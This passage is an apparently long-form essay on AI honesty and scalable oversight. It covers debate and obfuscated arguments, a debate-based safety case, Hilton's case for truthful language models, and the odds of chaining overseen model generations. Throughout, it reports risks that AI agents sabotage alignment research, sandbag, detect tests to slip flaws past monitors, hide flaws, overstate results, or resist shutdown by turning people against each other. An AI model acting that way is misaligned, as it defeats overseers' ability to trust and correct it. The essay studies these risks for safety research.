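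Real debaters may not be able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater could make an argument with a million steps, one of them false, without knowing which one. An opponent with time to check 1,000 steps would find the false one 0.1% of the time. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which the honest side knows that something is wrong but can't say where. Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, thinks later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect it. The good results from debates about short stories are therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

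Theorists have since looked for rules under which an honest debater can win anyway. One of the conditions Irving lists for such a result is that the first debater can answer the question correctly. A theorem about the game can't establish whether the trained model meets that condition.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what one based on debate would need before people could conclude that training rewards the behaviour they want:

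- **Debate:** a game that honest answers win.
- **Exploration guarantees:** reasons to believe that the model tried good strategies during training and didn't hold back.
- **A solution to obfuscated arguments.**
- **Good human input:** judges who are right about the small steps that reach them.

The full case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case makes four claims: the agent has become good at debating, this skill means it is mostly honest, it stays mostly honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

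The last claim limits where the case applies. A company can repeat a doubtful experiment, so an occasional false result does little damage, but the same level of honesty would not be enough where a single lie could be catastrophic. Within those limits, the sketch is helpful because each claim can be challenged separately and some can be studied experimentally. For example, sandwiching can provide evidence about the quality of human input, and planted flaws can provide evidence about whether a model can hold back in training without anyone noticing.

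People who know these arguments well still disagree about how strong they are. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate on scalable oversight between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky expected the alignment of superintelligent systems to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving strongly disagreed.

Yudkowsky's version of the claim is about institutions. A correct theorem about debate would not refute it, because somebody would still have to meet the theorem's conditions in a real training run, under competitive pressure. A developer would provide better evidence against it by writing a full safety case, letting hostile reviewers examine it, and then declining to use a model when one of the case's claims failed.

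### Questions to ask of a technique

The table applies the main questions to fine-tuning with the Wikipedia score and to an ELK-style method, the probe trained on Alice's easy questions.

| Question | Factuality tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the right answers come from in training? | A Wikipedia article | Labels on easy questions |
| Has it worked when the experimenter had answers that the overseer lacked? | No. Without an article there is no score | Yes, with an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions |
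| Is there a trend as the gap widens? | Not from tests on two small models | Not beyond questions that experts can answer |
| Did the failure arise naturally? | Yes | No. Researchers planted it |
| What if the model suspects a test? | Sincere mistakes still show, but deliberate ones may not | It matters less, unless suspicion also changes the internal activity that the probe reads |
| Does any argument cover uncheckable questions? | No | No. A human simulator fits the same easy labels |

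## What is the work worth if it does not transfer?

Under a strict transfer test, neither factuality tuning nor the probe trained on Alice's easy questions would have any value as safety research. Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT at OpenAI, made a detailed case for doing such work anyway in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He thought building truthful language models (LMs), though much easier, would be good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can.

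### Practice on a problem with the same structure

Hilton wanted a model that is useful for a wide range of language tasks, competitive with the best systems of its day, and truthful in the sense of rarely stating negligent falsehoods. The developers of an aligned AGI would face similar demands. Their system would have to compete with systems built with less care, or people would use those instead. It would have to avoid rare failures even more strictly, because a single bad enough failure could be a catastrophe. The developers would also need a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, and the system would have to keep behaving that way once it was in use.

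Hilton also saw signs that simply rewarding answers people approve of was starting to fail with WebGPT. Most alignment researchers expect the same method to fail with AGI. Anyone who kept trying to make such a model more truthful would need a better method, such as debate or criticism written by other models. They would also have to decide how a model should answer controversial questions, and how much helpfulness to give up for truthfulness.

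On this view, it doesn't matter much if the trained model soon becomes obsolete. Its developers keep the infrastructure and the experience, and they learn which training objectives break down and at what scale. The argument is convincing for skills that developers need however capable the model is, such as organising human feedback or attacking their own model. It is less convincing for learning to judge whether an objective has worked. Developers who practise on checkable questions can always look up the answer, and once they are used to that, they may not notice when they no longer can.

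Hilton contrasted this approach with projects that start from a method, such as Redwood's injury classifier, which tested adversarial training. A team that starts from a goal can use whatever works, and each project can build on the last. But such a team is more likely to lose sight of AGI or to do what companies would have done anyway. Hilton thought it plausible that projects that start from a method were the most valuable ones to add in 2022, and recommended truthful models as part of a portfolio.

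Hilton also gave numerical targets, which he called indicative. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the model's unhedged claims would not be negligent falsehoods. And 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system would be unable to get it to state a negligent falsehood within ten back-and-forth messages. He expected meeting these targets to take a lot of work but no fundamental insights.

The target for hostile researchers is much stricter than it looks. Suppose an ordinary conversation has ten replies, each with ten unhedged claims. If 99.9% of claims are acceptable, the chance of at least one negligent falsehood is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The target lets 10% of researchers trick the model, so they could get a falsehood barely more often than users who weren't trying. A model could still meet both targets and be a human simulator, because people can only count the falsehoods they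 recognise.

### Hilton's five conditions in late 2026

Hilton thought that work on truthful models had an advantage over other research if five things were true.

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI is 10 to 40 years away | Doubtful, though some forecasters still expect a date in this range |
| Its developers use something like modern deep learning | True of the leading systems so far |
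| Takeoff is slow | Doubtful |
| Alignment doesn't need vastly more theoretical insight | Unresolved |
| The current picture of the risks is incomplete | Probably still true |

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Counted from 2022, Hilton's range is 2032 to 2062. In November 2026, Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Later that month, Patel (2026) compared two other forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo gave AI a more than 50% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029 and expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil gave it around a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation was 2040. These milestones differ, but Hilton's first condition could easily hold on Erdil's forecast and would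 fail by about five years on Kokotajlo's.

Short timelines weaken the case for starting a long period of practice now, but they don't undo the practice developers have had since 2022. They favor work that researchers can finish and developers can use within a year or two. That doesn't automatically include worst-case work, because theoretical research might need decades.

The deep-learning condition has held up best, but not everyone expects that to last. Byrnes (2026) argues in *My AGI safety research* that human intelligence comes from a different and more powerful learning algorithm than language models use. If someone builds AI on that algorithm, experience with language models will be less useful.

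Hilton used "slow takeoff" to mean that capabilities would grow without sudden jumps, so that alignment could keep pace and people could catch dangerous misalignment early. He explained in the comments that he had a definition of Christiano's in mind. Christiano now considers a much faster takeoff possible. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He adds that if the resulting feedback loop is strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He calls the existing evidence very uncertain.

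Hilton's last condition concerned dangers other than power-seeking AI, including persuasion by AI, social upheaval, deliberate misuse and authoritarianism. The evidence about power-seeking has become stronger since 2022. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest that the resulting danger to human control is no longer just theoretical. This is more reason to work on power-seeking, but it doesn't reduce the other dangers.

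### Could people mistake mostly honest answers for a solution?

A commenter on Hilton's post feared that success would mislead people. The commenter pictured a language model as a program that answers by blending examples similar to the question. Such a model could honestly answer well over 90% of people's questions without going beyond familiar examples. The remaining questions would contain "basically the entire alignment problem squeezed into a smaller space", but researchers might dismiss them because a model that is honest 98% of the time makes the problem seem 98% solved.

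Suppose 200 out of 10,000 questions cannot be checked, and training raises the number of honest answers from 9,000 to 9,800. If all the improvement is on checkable questions, the score has risen by eight percentage points, but the model may be no more honest on the other 200 than before.

Hilton replied that the worry could mean that researchers would neglect robustness, that they would neglect ways to improve on unaided human supervision, or that people would read too much into the results. He agreed that all three were possible and that the value of the work could well depend on avoiding them. He concedes a lot here, because researchers have little control over how companies and journalists describe their results.

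The commenter then asked for artificial problems that would test a model in unfamiliar situations, arguing that resistance to malicious teenagers, for example, would help only a little in a future with much more advanced technology. Hilton thought adversarial training already covered this, because researchers would search for tasks on which the model stated negligent falsehoods and train it to do better on them. The commenter objected that adding hard examples with correct labels only widens the range of familiar situations, and that ordinary machine-learning researchers would do that without any thought of AGI.

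On adversarial training, later results favour the commenter. KataGo learned to resist the attacks in its training but kept losing to new versions of them. Researchers have also built the sort of artificial problems the commenter wanted, including strong models with weak supervisors and models trained to answer wrongly for Bob. They started these projects to study transfer rather than to make a truthful product, so the projects support the commenter's idea of using language models as a laboratory more than Hilton's choice of goal.

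### One generation at a time

Another of Hilton's commenters doubted that the speed of takeoff mattered so much. Even in a slow takeoff, techniques that make simple AI systems truthful might stop working as the systems get smarter, just as the methods that keep small children honest stop working as the children grow up. Or the techniques might keep working past human level, in which case a company with a few months' lead in a fast takeoff could use each generation of AI to oversee the next.

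In Garriga-Alonso's chain of models, a technique only has to work one generation up, which is a weaker requirement than transfer to superintelligence. But if the chain has ten independent steps that are each 95% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance is about 90%.

A technique that is unlikely to transfer all the way to superhuman AI may still be useful for the next model. If it has a 5% chance of working through ten equally hard and independent steps in capability, its chance at each step is about 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. A company about to train its next model would want a technique with those odds, though it would also want a replacement ready soon.

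The assumption of independence can be pessimistic. Suppose the only danger is one hidden weakness that would ruin every step, with a 5% chance of existing. Each step is still 95% reliable, but the steps now succeed or fail together, so the chance that all ten succeed is 95% instead of 60%. The argument is weaker if the risk grows as the models get further ahead of people. If the first step has a 1% chance of failing, the second 2%, and so on up to 10%, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 57%.

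Assuming independence is much more dangerous when there are several checks on the same model. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of flaws would together miss 0.1%. But a model that can tell when it is being tested might get the same flaw past all three, and then they would together miss 10%. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Gibbs reports Christiano's remark that AI systems can become aware of tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants. A flaw that gets through for this reason could also affect how the model helps oversee its successor.

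Developers can sometimes recover from a failed step if they notice the failure. Suppose an attempt to align the next model works 80% of the time, and developers notice three-quarters of the failures and try again. Of every 100 attempts, 80 succeed, 15 fail and are noticed, and 5 fail unnoticed. Because the 15 noticed failures are retried, a step eventually succeeds in 80 out of 85 cases, or 94%. The chance that ten steps in a row succeed is then 55%, compared with 11% if developers never notice a failure. If they notice 95% of failures, the chance rises to 88%, even though the alignment method is no better.

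A technique that doesn't make the next model safe could still be valuable if it makes that model's failures easier to see. Training a model to confess its mistakes might do this for one or two generations. For this to help, developers would have to be willing to stop when they found a problem, and have time to fix it before a competitor went ahead.

Experience can't yet establish how reliable a step is. Even if five generations in a row had been successes, that could be luck, since a reliability of only 55% per step would produce such a run about 5% of the time. People might also have counted a model as a success because it hid its flaws.

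Astral Codex Ten criticises a related argument by a writer named Nicholas, who compares AI to flying saucers. If someone invented flying saucers, he argues, engineers would keep them from crashing in the usual way, by testing them and patching the problems they found. The reply imagines Nicholas as a slave of demons in Hell. Few of the demons are even slightly cleverer than he is, and all of them are so slow that a task he does in a minute takes them hours. Would testing and patching work on him? The staged argument offers a partial answer, which is that the demons could use a captive only slightly faster than themselves to watch a faster one. But they would need captives they could trust at every speed, and some way of knowing that the captives were not helping each other.

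### AI systems that do alignment research

Leike's plan to have a trusted AI researcher help align later systems is a version of the staged argument. Leike calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adopts in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). An alignment MVP would do alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts.

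Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP. But people might be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence directly. In that case, an honesty technique that works up to the level of the best human researchers but fails beyond it could be part of a successful plan.

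People would still have to judge the research that the system produced. Carlsmith thinks that this depends on the type of research:

- **Improving a number**, such as a score on a benchmark. This is the easiest to check, and much research on AI capabilities is like this.
- **Normal science**, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. A lot of alignment research belongs here, and people have a good record of evaluating it.
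- **Conceptual research**, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. The record in comparable fields, such as philosophy and futurism, is much weaker.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking the conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run many studies of how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. If people could rule out scheming, where a model misleads them to gain power, Carlsmith thinks such studies could be extremely powerful even without much understanding of the model's internals. Work on honesty is useful because a dishonest automated researcher could spoil the studies.

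The plan could fail in other ways. A scheming model might sabotage research or pretend to be unable to do it. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A company might not give even a trustworthy automated researcher enough time or computing power.

Carlsmith finds some comfort in companies' desire to automate other fields where results are hard to judge, because it will lead them to spend heavily on the same problem. This is another version of the claim that customers will pay for reliability, and it has a similar weakness. In most other research, a company can tolerate mistakes that would be disastrous in alignment. General tools for judging science might also arrive too late, after AI capabilities have started to grow very quickly.

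*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* responds to an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, which it sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train a model on their own judgements, it may learn to repeat their mistakes.

One possible answer is that training can reward ways of reaching the truth instead of particular conclusions. A model could learn on checkable problems to look for evidence against its own ideas, state how confident it is, and change its mind when an experiment contradicts what it expected. If it kept these habits on harder problems, it could reach conclusions its trainers would not have, just as a student can use a teacher's methods to overturn the teacher's theory.

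This is plausible, and results on training with easy questions give it some support, though only on questions that experts could settle. A model might also learn to *look* careful, for example by listing objections that its graders like and that don't threaten its conclusion. The answer therefore still depends on whether truth-seeking transfers, though it may transfer more easily than a long list of correct opinions.

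Truthful behaviour on ordinary tasks is also only a beginning in the wider plan that Carlsmith (2025) sets out in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. The first of its four steps is to get an AI to follow instructions on "safe inputs". The aim is good behaviour on "dangerous inputs", situations in which the AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers can't practise on those in the same way, because they might not get another try after a single failure.

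Someone can be pleased with present models and still want work on the hard problems now, as Evan Hubinger does. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a median human would want, but he is very worried about future models. One of the hard problems is telling whether automated researchers' work is sabotage, which people need to be able to do before relying on them.

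Christiano's position in November 2026 has a similar tension. Although he gave no single current approach better than even odds, the hope, according to Patel, is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly becoming more capable. If that is the plan, it matters a great deal whether the first of those systems report their results honestly. But those odds are also a reason to look for new approaches, as Christiano does at the Alignment Research Center.

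### Social benefits and faster deployment

Truthful models might be worth having even if researchers learned nothing about superintelligence from them. Hilton thought they could improve how society functions, and that starting early could have compounding effects by setting norms. He called these benefits somewhat speculative.

They could also affect the larger risk. One commenter on Hilton's post thought that power-seeking AI would probably cause a catastrophe, and that persuasion tools had a more than 20% chance of first destroying people's ability to prevent it. In a 2026 lecture, Christiano described how an AI system might resist a shutdown by setting people with conflicting goals against each other. Gibbs reports that an ordinary person might not know whether to blame AI, the government or technology companies. A trustworthy model could help such a person find out, but one that merely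 repeated its users' existing beliefs would make the confusion worse.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that persuasion tools ruin public debate so badly that nobody can solve alignment, and otherwise a 50% chance that people solve it. The chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If truthful models reduce the risk from persuasion by a tenth, to 18%, the chance of success rises to 41%. One percentage point is a large benefit when survival is at stake, and it doesn't depend on any technique working on superhuman models. This benefit is part of N, the term in the value formula for benefits by other routes, so N can be too large to ignore when the stakes are high.

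The same is true of C, the harm from speeding up deployment. If more reliable models led to powerful AI sooner and left less time for safety research, the chance of solving alignment might fall. A drop from 50% to just under 49% would cancel the whole gain in this example.

Hilton acknowledged that truthfulness has economic value and might attract investment in larger models. He didn't consider this a major concern but called for special care over publication and deployment. He also thought companies were unlikely to do the same work anyway, because he didn't expect people outside the alignment community to start working on negligent falsehoods soon. That argument is weaker now that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic study hallucination themselves. Another factuality project probably has less effect, good or bad, than it would have had in 2022.

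If the shorter forecasts are right, time has also become more valuable. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, and wants them to pause algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. On that view, a month of delay could be worth more than a modest improvement in chatbots, and a factuality method that mainly helped companies sell AI agents sooner could do more harm than good.

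Some honesty work might help safety research more than it helps capabilities. When an AI agent overstates what it has achieved, a capabilities team can often catch this by checking a benchmark score, but a team working on conceptual alignment may have little except the agent's own account. If Carlsmith is right about which research is hardest to evaluate, training agents to admit doubts and failures should speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, whereas a technique for getting birthdays right in biographies would not.
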